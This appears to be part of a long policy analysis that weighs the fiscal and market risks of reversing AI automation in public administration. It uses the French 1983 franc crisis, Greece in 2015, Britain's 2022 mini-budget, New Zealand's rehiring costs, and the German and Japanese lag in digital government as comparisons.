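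Stasse may have changed his mind as the danger passed, which would have been sensible. In that case, the constraint was a temporary shortage of reserves, and a public that had heard there was no alternative could not have known when one became available.

Ministers who wanted to abandon a reversal of AI automation could make the same claim about rival states, and it would be harder to check. The French government's claim rested on reserves, which officials could count every day, but nobody publishes a daily figure for the investment a country loses because people rather than AI systems decide benefit applications. Voters could reasonably ask ministers which firms had left, or which loans had become more expensive, and whether the reversal was the cause.

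### What survived, and why

Most of the social reforms of 1981 and 1982 outlived the crisis. The fifth week of paid leave still exists. The 39-hour week lasted until a later Socialist government shortened it to 35 hours. The right to retire at 60 took effect on 1 April 1983, one week after Delors announced the austerity plan, and lasted until a 2010 law began to raise the age.

Other parts of the programme ended sooner, but not because of the currency crisis. After the right won the parliamentary election of 1986, it began selling the nationalised companies and abolished the wealth tax. The Socialists restored the tax after they returned to office in 1988.

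One reason for the difference is that the reforms raised costs once, while inflation raised them again every year. An extra week of leave and an hour less work each week raised the cost of an hour of labour by nearly 5% for an employer who kept pay the same. French inflation was about 7 points higher than German inflation in 1981, and the gap in prices widened in each of the following years. Devaluation could offset a single rise in costs, but as long as French prices rose faster than German ones, investors could expect another devaluation. Retirement at 60 fits this explanation less well because pensions became more expensive as the population aged, though that took decades.

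West Germany's demands also mattered. Its government and central bank wanted France to lower its deficits and inflation, and Warlouzet concludes that the resulting agreement was compatible with social policies. West Germany had its own generous welfare state and no obvious interest in how much holiday French workers took.

The reforms also had strong defenders at home. Fulla notes that the government kept talking to the unions, and that public employees had become a large part of the Socialist electorate. Ministers raised benefits for people who lost their jobs as old industries shrank, while cutting elsewhere.

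### Would a reversal provoke the same pressure?

The crisis had almost nothing to do with how French government offices worked. When INSEE, the national statistics institute, modelled the cuts, it assumed they would save only about 2 billion francs in the running costs of public administration, or 3% of the 65 billion. In the same years Anicet Le Pors, a Communist minister, extended and strengthened the legal protection of civil servants. His main law was dated 13 July 1983, less than four months after the austerity plan. France could still make its officials harder to dismiss even though investors and the German government had just forced it into a painful change of economic policy.

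France hired 170,000 of those officials, and their pay was part of the extra spending that drew in imports. Reversing the automation of government would also involve large-scale hiring. This could put similar pressure on the currency if a government borrowed to pay for it when inflation was already high, but the sums may be much smaller. As a share of GDP, the yearly cuts that New Zealand's Greens promised to undo are less than a fifth of the French stimulus, though undoing full automation would cost more.

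Few rich countries now have a pegged exchange rate to defend, as France did. New Zealand has let its currency float since 1985, so its central bank could let it fall rather than run down its reserves, though voters would notice more expensive imports. Euro countries have no currency of their own for investors to sell, so pressure on them comes through the bond market. However, capital can now leave a country far more easily than in 1983, when a French family could take only a few hundred dollars on holiday abroad.

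The French crisis is a poor test of whether slower administration would make a state uncompetitive, because France got into trouble while it was growing faster than its neighbours. If returning government work from AI to people slowed growth, households would buy fewer imports, and the trade balance might improve for a while. The harm would build up over years, unlike the run on the franc.

The timing of the market reaction may apply better to reversing AI automation. Investors sold francs the day after the election, before Mitterrand had signed anything, because they expected a devaluation. A party that promised to bring back human officials could face the same reaction before it had hired any, especially if it had not said how it would pay them.

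## What bond markets punished in Greece in 2015 and Britain in 2022

A country that uses the euro has no currency of its own for investors to sell, but savers can still empty its banks. They nearly did so in Greece in 2015, under a new government that also tried to rehire public employees its predecessors had dismissed. This makes the Greek case closer than the French one to a reversal of AI automation, though the Greek jobs were lost to budget cuts, not software. Britain's trouble in 2022 was over tax cuts. The British case is useful because researchers have data on nearly every trade in British government bonds, and have used them to estimate how much of the fall in prices came from the budget itself.

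### Savers and official lenders in Greece

Since 2010 Greece had relied on loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which demanded deep spending cuts in return. By 2015 these official lenders held about four-fifths of its debt. On 25 January voters elected Syriza, a left-wing party led by Alexis Tsipras that had promised to end the cuts.

Within days, private investors pushed the yield on Greek ten-year bonds, the interest rate implied by their market price, above 10%. This hurt Greece less than it would have hurt a country that borrowed from private investors, because Greece was selling hardly any long-term bonds. Bank depositors did more damage. Household and company deposits in Greek banks fell from about €164 billion at the end of November 2014 to about €122 billion at the end of June 2015. Many depositors feared that Greece would leave the euro and that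 their savings would become drachmas worth much less.

Greek banks covered customers' withdrawals by borrowing euros from the central bank against collateral. In February 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans. The banks then relied on emergency loans from the Bank of Greece, which cost more and which the ECB could cap. The ECB raised the cap many times, from about €60 billion in February to about €89 billion in late June.

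In the early hours of 27 June, Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' latest terms. The next day the ECB refused to raise the cap further, and the government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 30 June Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms, but eight days later Tsipras accepted a third loan programme, of up to €86 billion, with conditions that many Greeks thought were harsher.

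Private savers caused the run, but official lenders decided when Greece could no longer fund it. Only the lenders had a list of demands. Savers who moved their money to Frankfurt wanted to keep it safe, not to change how many cleaners the finance ministry employed.

### What happened to the rehired workers

The lenders did have views on staffing. In March journalists asked Giorgos Katrougalos, the minister responsible for the civil service, whether the lenders might veto nearly 15,000 hirings and rehirings that the government wanted that year, according to Proto Thema's *Govt announces public sector hirings rehirings* (2015). In early May parliament passed a law to reinstate dismissed staff. The law's title, as given in the Greek Government Gazette's *Εκδημοκρατισμός της Διοίκησης* (2015), covers both correcting injustices and electronic government. According to Greek Reporter, the same bill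 moved public bodies' cash reserves to the central bank so that the state could keep paying its debts.

The rehiring itself cost little. A wire report in Pulse Nigeria, *Greece to rehire cleaning ladies school guards laid off under austerity*, gives the cost as €33.5 million a year for 3,928 workers, or about 0.02% of Greek GDP. Roughly half of them had lost their jobs outright. The others were in a reserve on partial pay, and an official said that the year's budget already covered the cost. Depositors withdrew about €42 billion by the end of June, including about €30 billion by the end of April, before the law passed. Syriza had promised the rehiring before it took office, so the timing doesn't prove that savers ignored it, but it seems very unlikely that a €33.5 million expense caused the withdrawals.

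The official lenders objected anyway. The law added to spending and broke Greece's promise to them not to undo the agreed reforms on its own while talks continued. The July agreement required Greece to reconsider such laws or find equivalent savings. iefimerida's *Greece has to overturn the reinstatement of 9,000 civil servants*, which uses a much higher count of the workers, predicted that most would lose their jobs again. No second mass dismissal seems to have followed, but it is unclear how many workers kept their posts.

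A year later the lenders blocked hiring more openly. The number of teachers had fallen from 185,917 in 2009 to 134,413, and the education minister planned to recruit 20,000 by 2018. The IMF and the European lenders objected, and the government suspended the plan in July 2016, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions. After the loan programme ended in 2018, Greece appointed thousands of permanent teachers.

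The lenders of a government that depends on rescue loans could therefore stop it directly from reversing automation, whatever private investors think of the reversal. This is a danger for the many poorer countries that borrow from the IMF, which has sometimes limited public wage bills in its programmes and could ask for automated tax offices too. New Zealand and Britain do not borrow on such terms, so they would face only private investors.

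### Britain's mini-budget

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year in what became known as the mini-budget. The cuts were the biggest for 50 years and would have reached about 1.5% of GDP by 2026–27, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Blowing the budget* (Bell, Broome and colleagues, 2022). Kwarteng planned to borrow to fund them, on top of borrowing about £60 billion for six months of help with energy bills. The Institute for Fiscal Studies expected the government to borrow £190 billion that year, or 7.5% of national income. Inflation was close to 10%, and Kwarteng had not let the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent fiscal watchdog, publish a forecast.

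Investors sold the pound and British government bonds, known as gilts. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the next few days in a letter to Parliament.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Change in long-term gilt yields, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | The Bank of England announces its interest rate decision | up about 0.2 |
| 23 September | Kwarteng announces the mini-budget | up 0.3 |
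| 26 September | Pension fund managers warn that they may have to sell gilts | up about 0.5 |
| 27 September | Yields fall in the morning, then rise again | down 0.2, then up 0.67 |
| 28 September | The Bank of England announces that it will buy gilts | down more than 1 |

Before that week, the largest one-day rise in 30-year yields since 2000 had been 0.29 percentage points. The pound also fell about 4% against the dollar on the day of the announcement. Investors who turn away from a government's debt can affect all of its markets, though not always at the same time. OMFIF's *The devils we forgot to model* (2026) explains how a weaker currency can follow a fall in bond prices a week later, and higher inflation after some months.

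### How much came from the pension funds

Many British employers had promised their staff fixed pensions, and the present cost of those promises rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves, pension schemes put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which added borrowed money and bought gilts. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, give the example of a scheme with £100. It puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys gilts worth £150. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth £120, which only covers the fund's debt. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but its trustees may need days to approve sending the fund more money. The fund has to sell gilts in the meantime, which lowers the price for every other fund.

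The economists Bandera and Stevens (2024), in *Monetary policy consequences of financial stability interventions*, give a simple formula for this spiral. The total fall in price is the original fall multiplied by

1 / (1 − *D*), with *D* = *B* × (*ℓ* − 1) × *q*

where *B* is the quantity of bonds that the funds hold, *ℓ* is the ratio of their assets to their own capital, and *q* is how far the price falls for each bond they sell. If the funds borrow nothing, *ℓ* is 1, *D* is 0 and there is no spiral. If *D* is one half, the price falls twice as far as the news alone would have taken it. At 0.8 it falls five times as far.

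*Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) compared gilts of nearly the same maturity within the same hour. The gilts differed mainly in how much of each the LDI funds had held at the start of September 2022. News about the budget should have affected these gilts equally, so any extra fall in those the funds held probably came from the funds' selling. At the worst point the extra fall was about 7%, and it had disappeared by the end of October. Twenty-year gilts had fallen by nearly 15% in the week to 27 September, so the funds caused roughly half of the fall, which makes *D* in the formula about one half.

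Pinter and colleagues think half may be an underestimate, because their method leaves out any effect of the selling on gilts in general. Losses on index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, also suggest a larger effect. Twenty-year index-linked gilts lost 27.6% even though expected inflation was, if anything, rising, and Bandera and Stevens attribute the discrepancy to the funds' forced sales.

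Kwarteng was only partly responsible for the other half. The Bank of England was preparing to sell gilts it had bought in earlier years. Together with the extra government borrowing, this would have raised official sales from roughly £10 billion to £25 billion a month, according to the research institute NIESR (2024). Interest rates were also rising in other countries.

The economist Thomas Laubach found in a 2009 study of American data that long-term interest rates rise by about a quarter of a point when the expected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. By that rule of thumb, the tax cuts alone, at 1.5% of GDP, should have raised yields by a little under 0.4 points. Yields on 30-year bonds rose by about 1.3 points between Friday morning and Tuesday evening, and half of that is 0.65. The rule is too rough to read much into the gap between 0.4 and 0.65, but the gap would make sense if investors also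 disliked borrowing on this scale without a forecast while inflation was high.

The funds had sold only about £6 billion of gilts, net of purchases, when the Bank stepped in, according to Bank Underground's *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023). But managers had warned of at least £50 billion more in sales, in a market where daily trading was normally about £12 billion. Hedge funds had plenty of cash but seem to have held back from buying until prices fell further. The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October and spent £19.3 billion in total, or 0.9% of GDP.

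The European Central Bank capped its help to Greece, while the Bank of England bought bonds at once. The Bank of England was protecting pension funds, not the tax cuts, and it set an end date for the purchases and kept to it. Bandera and Stevens estimate that raising the Bank's interest rate by no more than 0.05 percentage points was enough to stop such brief purchases from adding to inflation. Holding the gilts for years might have required a rise of 0.2 to 0.4 points. A country with its own currency can stop a panic with little increase in interest rates, but it would need a larger increase to finance a budget that investors dislike in the same way.

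A government planning a reversal could not easily know in advance whether its financial system had a similar weakness. In 2018, British regulators checked whether the biggest pension schemes could cope with a sudden rise of one percentage point in interest rates. The 2022 rise was bigger, and the funds in the most trouble were those shared by small schemes, where more than 20 schemes might have to agree to send money.

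### What the government gave up and what it kept

Kwarteng first dropped his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax, on 3 October. The plan had caused a great deal of anger but would have cost only about £2 billion a year. Gilt yields were climbing again by the second week of October. On 14 October Truss let corporation tax rise after all and replaced Kwarteng with Jeremy Hunt, as Tax Journal's *Chancellor reverses mini budget tax measures* (2022) reported. The corporation tax rise was worth about £18 billion a year. On 17 October Hunt withdrew almost all the tax measures that Parliament had not yet passed and limited the help with energy bills (Hunt, *Chancellor Statement*, 2022). Gilt yields fell sharply that day, and Truss announced her resignation three days later.

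Hunt put the total saving at around £32 billion a year. About £6 billion of this came from cancelling an income tax cut that an earlier finance minister, Rishi Sunak, had already promised. Bell, Corlett and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Cutting tax cuts* that, excluding that cancellation, Hunt had reversed 60% of the mini-budget's tax cuts. The other 40% went ahead at a cost of about £18 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP, mostly from cancelling a rise in National Insurance, a tax on earnings.

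Investors apparently did not mind which taxes the government cut as long as it could pay for the cuts. A month later, Hunt announced about £55 billion a year of tax rises and spending cuts, which funded the tax cuts that survived. A government that wanted to bring back officials could similarly announce a tax rise on the same day to pay for them.

### What investors watch

In the 1990s, the political scientist Layna Mosley tested claims that financial markets disliked left-leaning governments by interviewing people who worked in the markets and analysing what determined interest rates in rich democracies (Mosley 2019). The resulting article, *Room to Move* (2000), concludes that these governments face "strong but narrowly defined" pressure from bond investors. Investors watch inflation and the deficit closely but pay little attention to how a government divides its spending between programmes.

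One reason is that information takes time to collect. A fund manager with bonds from 20 countries can read 20 inflation figures in a minute, but would need a large staff to follow 20 welfare ministries. That work would bring little gain as long as rich countries repay their debts. Investors who buy poorer countries' bonds look at much more, because default is more likely there.

Britain in 2022 fits this well. Investors sold the bonds of a right-wing government that was cutting taxes on companies and high earners, so sympathy for its politics did not protect it. Greece in 2015 fits less well, because the country already depended on official loans and its savers were worried about the euro, a larger matter than a deficit.

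Later research mostly supports Mosley's conclusion but raises a few doubts. In 2020 Mosley, Victoria Paniagua and Erik Wibbels found little sign that bond investors respond to microeconomic policy changes such as labour market reforms, and reorganising a ministry seems to be a similar kind of change. However, a 2018 study of 23 rich countries from 1995 to 2014 by Zsófia Barta and Alison Johnston found that credit rating agencies were more likely to take negative action under left-wing governments, especially newly elected ones. A party that won an election by promising more officials might therefore get a worse rating than its figures justified. The economist Maurice Obstfeld warns more broadly that free movement of capital can limit governments' ability to reach their own economic and social goals in several ways, of which deficits are only one.

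Investors have also tolerated higher public spending in Britain. In October 2024 a Labour government raised planned spending by about £70 billion a year, or roughly 2% of GDP, and covered about half of it with higher taxes. It published a full independent forecast the same day. Ten-year yields rose by up to a quarter of a percentage point over two days but did not spiral. By then pension funds held more cash against such a rise, so the calm cannot be credited to the budget alone.

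### What rehiring would cost

If investors watch deficits, the cost of rehiring matters more to them than the reason for it. New Zealand's official figures are good enough for a rough estimate of that cost. Departments spent NZ$7,044.5 million on their workforce in the year to June 2026, including NZ$441.8 million on contractors and consultants, according to the Public Service Commission's *Workforce size*.

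The 8,700 posts that the government planned to cut are 13.6% of the 63,912 that the core public service had at the end of June. At the average cost, refilling them would take

0.136 × NZ$7,044.5 million ≈ NZ$959 million a year

or about NZ$899 million if contractors are left out. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Gross Domestic Product (M5)* gives output for the four quarters of 2025, which adds up to NZ$444.8 billion. Refilling the posts would therefore cost about 0.2% of GDP a year. Getting from the June figure to the target of 55,000, which the Ministry for Regulation's *OIA Response Public service transformation* (2026) confirms, would take a slightly larger cut of 8,912 posts, but the share of GDP hardly changes.

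| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Greece's reinstated workers, 2015 | €33.5 million | 0.02% |
| Refilling 8,700 New Zealand posts | NZ$959 million | 0.2% |
| British tax cuts that survived, 2022 | about £18 billion | 0.6% |
| All the mini-budget's tax cuts, 2022 | about £45 billion | 1.5% |
| New Zealand's whole core public service | NZ$7.04 billion | 1.6% |

By Laubach's rule of thumb, borrowing to refill 8,700 posts would raise long-term interest rates by about 0.05 points, and yields often move that much on an ordinary day. The bottom row is more worrying. If AI systems had replaced the entire core public service and a government borrowed to hire everyone back, the cost would slightly exceed that of the tax cuts that brought down Truss. The shock would still be slower, because a government could not hire 64,000 people at once.

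The estimate uses average pay, which may be wrong for these particular jobs, and a government in a hurry might have to pay more. It also leaves out the cost of desks, computers, managers and training for new officials. If recruiting and training each person cost half a year's salary, the one-off bill for 8,700 people would be about NZ$450 million, or 0.1% of GDP. The figures also exclude teachers, nurses and police. The whole public sector employs about 477,400 people, nearly a fifth of all workers, so a country that had automated much of its teaching or health care would face a much larger bill.

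Other omissions make the estimate too high. The government would save whatever it had been paying for the AI systems. It would also get some of the wages back in tax. An official on the average salary of about NZ$103,000 pays roughly 23% in income tax, though some of these officials would otherwise pay tax in other jobs.

### When slower growth reaches the bond market

The wage bill may not be the largest effect on public finances. A government's debt stays the same size relative to the economy if its budget surplus before interest payments, as a share of GDP, equals

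(*i* − *g*) × *b*

where *i* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of the economy and *b* is the debt as a share of GDP. Any fall in *g* raises the surplus that the government needs. Britain's debt was about 97% of GDP in August 2022. If a reversal lowered growth by half a point a year, a government with that much debt would have to find nearly 0.5% of GDP a year in extra taxes or cuts, which is more than twice the cost of refilling New Zealand's 8,700 posts. With debt of 50% of GDP it would need about 0.25%.

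Reversing AI automation of government could affect the interest rate investors demand even if they do not follow the policy, because any resulting slowdown in growth would show up in forecasts of debt. Investors might react years later, when few people remembered the cause, though a rating agency could react sooner by including slower growth in its forecast. Nobody has shown that a reversal would lower growth by half a percentage point, and the effect could be far smaller.

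Rivals matter because investors compare countries. If automated states spent 1% of GDP less on administration every year and used the money to reduce their debts, their bonds would gradually look safer than those of a state that had gone back to human officials. That state would lose ground to its rivals, but how much would depend on what they did with the savings. A government that spends the savings, as New Zealand's ministers planned to, does not reduce its debt.

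## What slow administration has cost countries that lag in digital government

Several rich countries, the largest being Germany and Japan, kept slow, paper-based offices while their neighbours moved online. If slow administration greatly reduces growth or investment, some of the loss should be visible in these countries after years of lagging.

Germany is an imperfect comparison for a state reversing AI automation. It has had no transition costs. The countries ahead of it mostly put forms and records online, and their officials still decide many cases, so a state that declined to follow them gave up much less than a state that gave up AI would.

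### What the rankings measure

The United Nations ranks its members every two years by an E-Government Development Index. According to the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024), a country's score is

(*S* + *T* + *H*) / 3

where *S* is the index for online services, *T* for telecommunications and *H* for human capital. Only a third of the score depends on what the government itself does, so a rich country with good schools and fast phones scores well even if its offices are slow. In the United Nations' *2024 E-Government Development Index* (2024), Germany came 12th with 0.938 and Denmark first with 0.985, a gap of less than 5%. Japan was just behind Germany. In the 2026 edition, published on 19 November, South Korea came first (Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) lists the rest of the top ten), and it did so despite a weaker score for online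 services, as EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026) noted.

For the EU's *eGovernment Benchmark 2026* (van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues, 2026), trained "mystery shoppers" tested more than 14,000 websites in November 2025. They checked 96 services that people need when they move house, lose a job or start a company. The headline score is the average of what a country's own residents can do online and what people from other EU countries can do. Across the EU, services for citizens score 94.0 for residents and 75.3 for people from other EU countries, an average of 84.6. Services for businesses score 98.8 and 78.4, an average of 88.6.

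Neither ranking measures how long an office takes to decide after it receives a form, so a country could earn a perfect score and still keep applicants waiting for a year. The rankings also don't measure whether the decision is right, or whether a person or a machine made it. Both cover administrations that use little AI. Van der Linden and colleagues found that fewer than half of the government portals they analysed offered AI-powered live support, and most of the chatbots could handle only basic requests.

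### Germany's Online Access Act

In June 2017 Angela Merkel, then chancellor, said Germany was more of a developing country when it came to online government, as the legal scholar Jonas Botta later told a parliamentary committee. The Online Access Act followed that August. It obliged federal, state and local governments to offer their services online by the end of 2022, according to the IT-Planungsrat (2025), the council that coordinates their IT.

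They missed the deadline. In *Stellungnahme von Malte Spitz*, Spitz (2023) told the same committee that five years of work had not come close to the goal. In January 2026, three years after the deadline, only 823 of 7,509 services (11%) accepted online applications throughout Germany, according to *Behörden-Digimeter 2026* (Büchel, Gruben and Röhl, 2026). A business campaign paid for this study, but the data come from the government. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most advanced state, 57% of the services were not online in any municipality, compared with 85% in Saarland.

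Official figures had looked better for years because the government sorted services into about 575 bundles, some with hundreds of services in them, and counted a bundle as finished once one service in it was online. That service could still require applicants to send some documents on paper. Even by this generous count, no state had more than 291 bundles in place across its whole territory.

The act requires the entire procedure to work online, including documents. Büchel and colleagues found that federal offices had managed this for 36% of their services, and states and municipalities for 14% of theirs, though some of the latter may have been online in only one town. Only one service in the country, a simple enquiry to the residents' register, drew its data automatically from government records.

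Germany's states and municipalities are responsible for about three-quarters of the services, and the federal government can't order them to adopt software that another state has built. Bremen led the development of an online package for registering a craft business. Seven states, including Bremen, now offer about 90% of it, Baden-Württemberg offers 5%, and Hesse and Saxony-Anhalt offer none. Federalism only partly explains these gaps, since Austria is also a federation and runs common portals that work.

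Germany has meanwhile fallen further behind the EU average. The first row of the table comes from the European Commission's *Germany 2024 Digital Decade Country Report* (2024), and the German scores in the other two rows come from the Commission's *Germany Digital Decade Short Country Report 2026* (2026).

| Year of data | Citizens' services, Germany | Citizens' services, EU | Business services, Germany | Business services, EU |
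|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| 2024 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 86.2 |
| 2025 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 77.8 | 88.6 |

The German government that took office in May 2025 created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation. In December it agreed more than 200 measures with the states, nearly all with target dates, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). The previous coalition had also made digitalisation a priority, but Büchel and colleagues think it achieved very little.

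### Putting a price on lagging

The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, estimated that heavy bureaucracy costs Germany up to €146 billion a year in lost output. It also estimated that output would be €96 billion a year higher if Germany matched Denmark in digital administration (*Bureaucracy in Germany Costs 146 Billion Euros a Year*, 2024).

The ifo Institute's *Entgangene Wirtschaftsleistung durch hohen Bürokratieaufwand* bases its larger estimate on an index of paperwork built from the World Bank's Doing Business surveys, which record such things as the days needed for a building permit and the hours needed for a tax return. It counts the largest 1% of yearly falls in this index as major reforms, which took place in 27 countries. It then compares how GDP per head changed in those countries and in countries without a reform, allowing for permanent differences between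 countries and for trends that affected them all. GDP per head was 4.6% higher on average after a reform, and the effect grew from 1.6% in the first year to 8.3% after ten.

The Danish comparison repeats this with an EU index of online services for businesses from 2014 to 2020. Nine countries' scores jumped suddenly, by an average of 14.3 points, about the gap between Germany's average of 83.7 and Denmark's 98.3. The jumps were associated with 2.7% higher income per head, and 2.7% of German output is roughly €96 billion.

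That estimate is fragile. It rests on 162 observations, and the margin of error runs from about 0.3% to 5.1%, or from €11 billion to €180 billion a year. The data start in 2014 and five of the nine jumps happened that year, so there is almost no earlier period to compare them with. Several of the nine countries, including Greece, Latvia and Croatia, were recovering from deep slumps and would probably have grown faster anyway. Germany is also one of the nine, so it should already have had such a gain, yet its economy has done worse than its euro zone peers since 2018, as Martinez pointed out in *Bureaucracy costs Germany up to 146 billion euros per year, Ifo says*.

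The equation also has an odd consequence. ifo allowed the benefit of a digital jump to depend on how much paperwork a country has, and found

effect on income = 2.7% + 5.2% × *B*

where *B* is how far the country's paperwork lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. For a country one standard deviation below average, *B* is −1 and the effect is −2.5%. Taken literally, putting services online would make the best-run countries poorer, which is hard to believe.

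The €146 billion estimate rests on more data, with 2,910 observations, but it also has problems. Governments that cut paperwork sharply often change taxes, trade rules or labour law in the same years. The World Bank stopped publishing Doing Business in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. In 2025 ifo applied a similar method to Switzerland and again found a loss of about 5% of income per head, although Switzerland compares well with other countries on ifo's own index and is much richer than Sweden, whose low level of paperwork was the target for Germany (ifo Institute (2025)). Munich's chamber of commerce, which campaigns against red tape, paid for the German study.

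Even so, lagging in digital government probably costs countries something. If matching Denmark raised GDP by only a quarter of what ifo estimates, the gain would still be about 0.7% of GDP, several times the wage bill for refilling New Zealand's 8,700 posts.

### Studies of single delays

Studies of one procedure at a time can separate cause and effect better, though many come from poorer countries. Uruguay's customs service chose partly at random which shipments to inspect, which let Christian Volpe Martincus and colleagues measure the effect of delays. They found in a 2015 paper that a 10% longer customs delay cut exports by 3.8%. In Tajikistan, Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen randomly encouraged some small firms to file their taxes online. Those that did saved about five hours a month. Average tax payments hardly changed, but firms that had probably been evading tax paid twice as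 much, apparently because they no longer had an inspector to collude with.

Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues studied Indian and Indonesian regions that moved bidding for public works online. They found no fall in prices, but roads in India got better and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays.

Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber compared plots of land in Los Angeles with and without approval to build, and found that developers paid about 50% more for approved plots. That premium covers the risk of refusal and years of haggling with neighbours and planners, as well as the time an official spends on the file. Software could reduce only some of that risk and delay.

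Other governments got much faster without automating any decisions. Miriam Bruhn studied Mexican towns that opened one-stop offices for new businesses, which cut the wait from about a month to a day or two. The number of registered businesses rose by 5% and employment by 2.2%. In Pakistan, a 2002 reform gave judges in some districts extra training but no extra staff. Matthieu Chemin found that these judges handled a quarter more cases and that new firms appeared at a 50% higher rate. He estimated the gain at about 0.5% of GDP, for a programme that cost about 0.1%.

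These results suggest that a government would do harm if it let queues grow after a reversal. It would lose less if it reorganised its offices first, because much of the measured gain came from shorter procedures and better-trained people. For Germany, ifo similarly estimated a much larger gain from simplifying paperwork than from putting it online.

### Japan's seals and faxes

Japan is a useful comparison because its weakness was old office habits rather than federalism. Its excellent phone networks and schools help explain why it ranks next to Germany in the UN index. Yet when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, doctors were still faxing handwritten case reports to health centres. The government offered every resident 100,000 yen and let people apply online, but some municipalities stopped accepting online applications because staff had to check each one by hand against the residents' register.

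Taro Kono, then Japan's minister for administrative reform, found nearly 15,000 procedures that required a personal seal and announced that all but 83 would drop it. The Digital Agency opened in September 2021. Its first minister, Takuya Hirai, had called the pandemic response a "digital defeat". Progress has been uneven. In 2021 Kono tried to end the use of faxes in ministries but gave up after officials raised several hundred objections. Rules requiring people to submit data on floppy disks survived until 2024.

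Japanese voters punished a botched attempt to catch up more visibly than they had punished the lag. In 2023 the public learned that thousands of health insurance records were linked to the wrong people's national ID numbers. Support for Fumio Kishida's government fell, and he had to order a review of the whole system.

### What the laggards kept

Neither Germany nor Japan lost any sovereignty because of slow administration, and lenders seem not to have minded it. In 2025, eight years after the Online Access Act, all three big rating agencies still gave Germany their top grade. Japan's rating has fallen, but the agencies blamed its debt and weak growth. Estonia, which came second in the UN ranking in 2024, has a lower rating than Germany, and its economy shrank by about 3% in 2023 as the war in Ukraine hurt its trade. Online services may help a small country, but not enough to outweigh a shock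 of that size.

Germany fell from 6th to 24th in the IMD business school's competitiveness ranking in ten years, according to Demmelhuber, Dörr and colleagues in *Firmenbefragung zum Thema Bürokratie in Deutschland*. Higher energy prices, Chinese competition in cars and an ageing workforce are obvious explanations, and German government offices were already slow when the country ranked 6th. But Germany's score on ifo's paperwork index stayed the same for 15 years while other rich countries cut theirs. Part of the fall could therefore be due to other countries reducing paperwork while Germany did not, though nobody has worked out how much.

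In surveys for the German civil service federation, the share of people who thought the state could cope with its tasks fell from about a third in 2019 to about a quarter in 2024. The industry association Bitkom (2026) argues that trust in the state depends on modern, digital offices. However, its members sell the software for them, and inflation, war and migration must have hurt confidence too. No German government has lost office mainly because of paper-based administration.

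### Foreign competition or complaints at home

Germany's record is evidence against the idea that foreign competition drives laggards to catch up. Competition should have led it to start with services for companies, and the regions that depend most on trade should have moved fastest, but neither happened. Germany's score for business services has hardly changed since 2023. Parents can apply online for the parental allowance almost everywhere, while many craft businesses still can't register online.

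The German states are an even better test, since a firm can move from one to another without changing its language, currency or most of its law. In December 2025, Baden-Württemberg, home of Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, offered 964 services online statewide, the fewest of any state, while Hamburg offered 1,615, according to the Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2026* (2026). If slow offices drove away many companies, Baden-Württemberg, one of the richest states, would have had good reason to put more services online.

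Emergencies at home seem to have mattered more. Sogeti, which helps produce the EU's benchmark, reports that the big improvements came during the Covid pandemic, when people could not visit offices, and that progress has been slow since. The pandemic also prompted Japan's reforms. Staff shortages are another domestic reason to digitise. ifo warns that German offices may become unable to do all their work as staff retire unless they adopt digital procedures.

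Comparisons with other countries have still shaped the argument. Merkel's remark was one, and every summer Bitkom publishes a ranking that shows who has overtaken Germany. ntv's *Deutschland im EU-Vergleich auf Rang 17 abgerutscht* (2026) reported that Germany dropped three places to 17th in August 2026. Companies complained about having to fill in the forms and pointed to Denmark and Sweden to show that the forms were avoidable. These comparisons had limited effect, perhaps because Germany was second among the five large EU countries in Bitkom's ranking (*EU-Digitalranking* (2026)) and ministers can accept trailing Denmark if France does too.

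Complaints would probably be louder after a reversal of automation than they are now in Germany, where most people have never had a fast public service. People who had got a permit in an afternoon and then had to wait two months for the next would know what they had lost.

### How much wider the gap could get

Germany's rivals were only modestly better, and AI could create a much larger gap between human offices and automated ones. ifo's digital index can't measure that gap, because Denmark, Estonia and Ireland had already reached its maximum of 100 by 2019. A country that went on to automate its decisions would score no higher than one that had only finished putting its forms online.

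The gap in speed alone has a limit, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a German permit takes six months and a Danish one four, so Denmark leads by two months. If Denmark then automated and decided instantly, its lead would grow to six months and could never exceed that unless the German office got slower. If the loss of income rose in proportion, ifo's 2.7% would become about 8%. That would be a serious loss, roughly equal to growing half a percentage point slower each year for 16 years, but far from the collapse that would let rivals displace a state. The 8% estimate would be too low if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. It would be too high if the human office kept its online forms and shared records, as it surely would, because a reversal changes who decides and doesn't require a return to paper.

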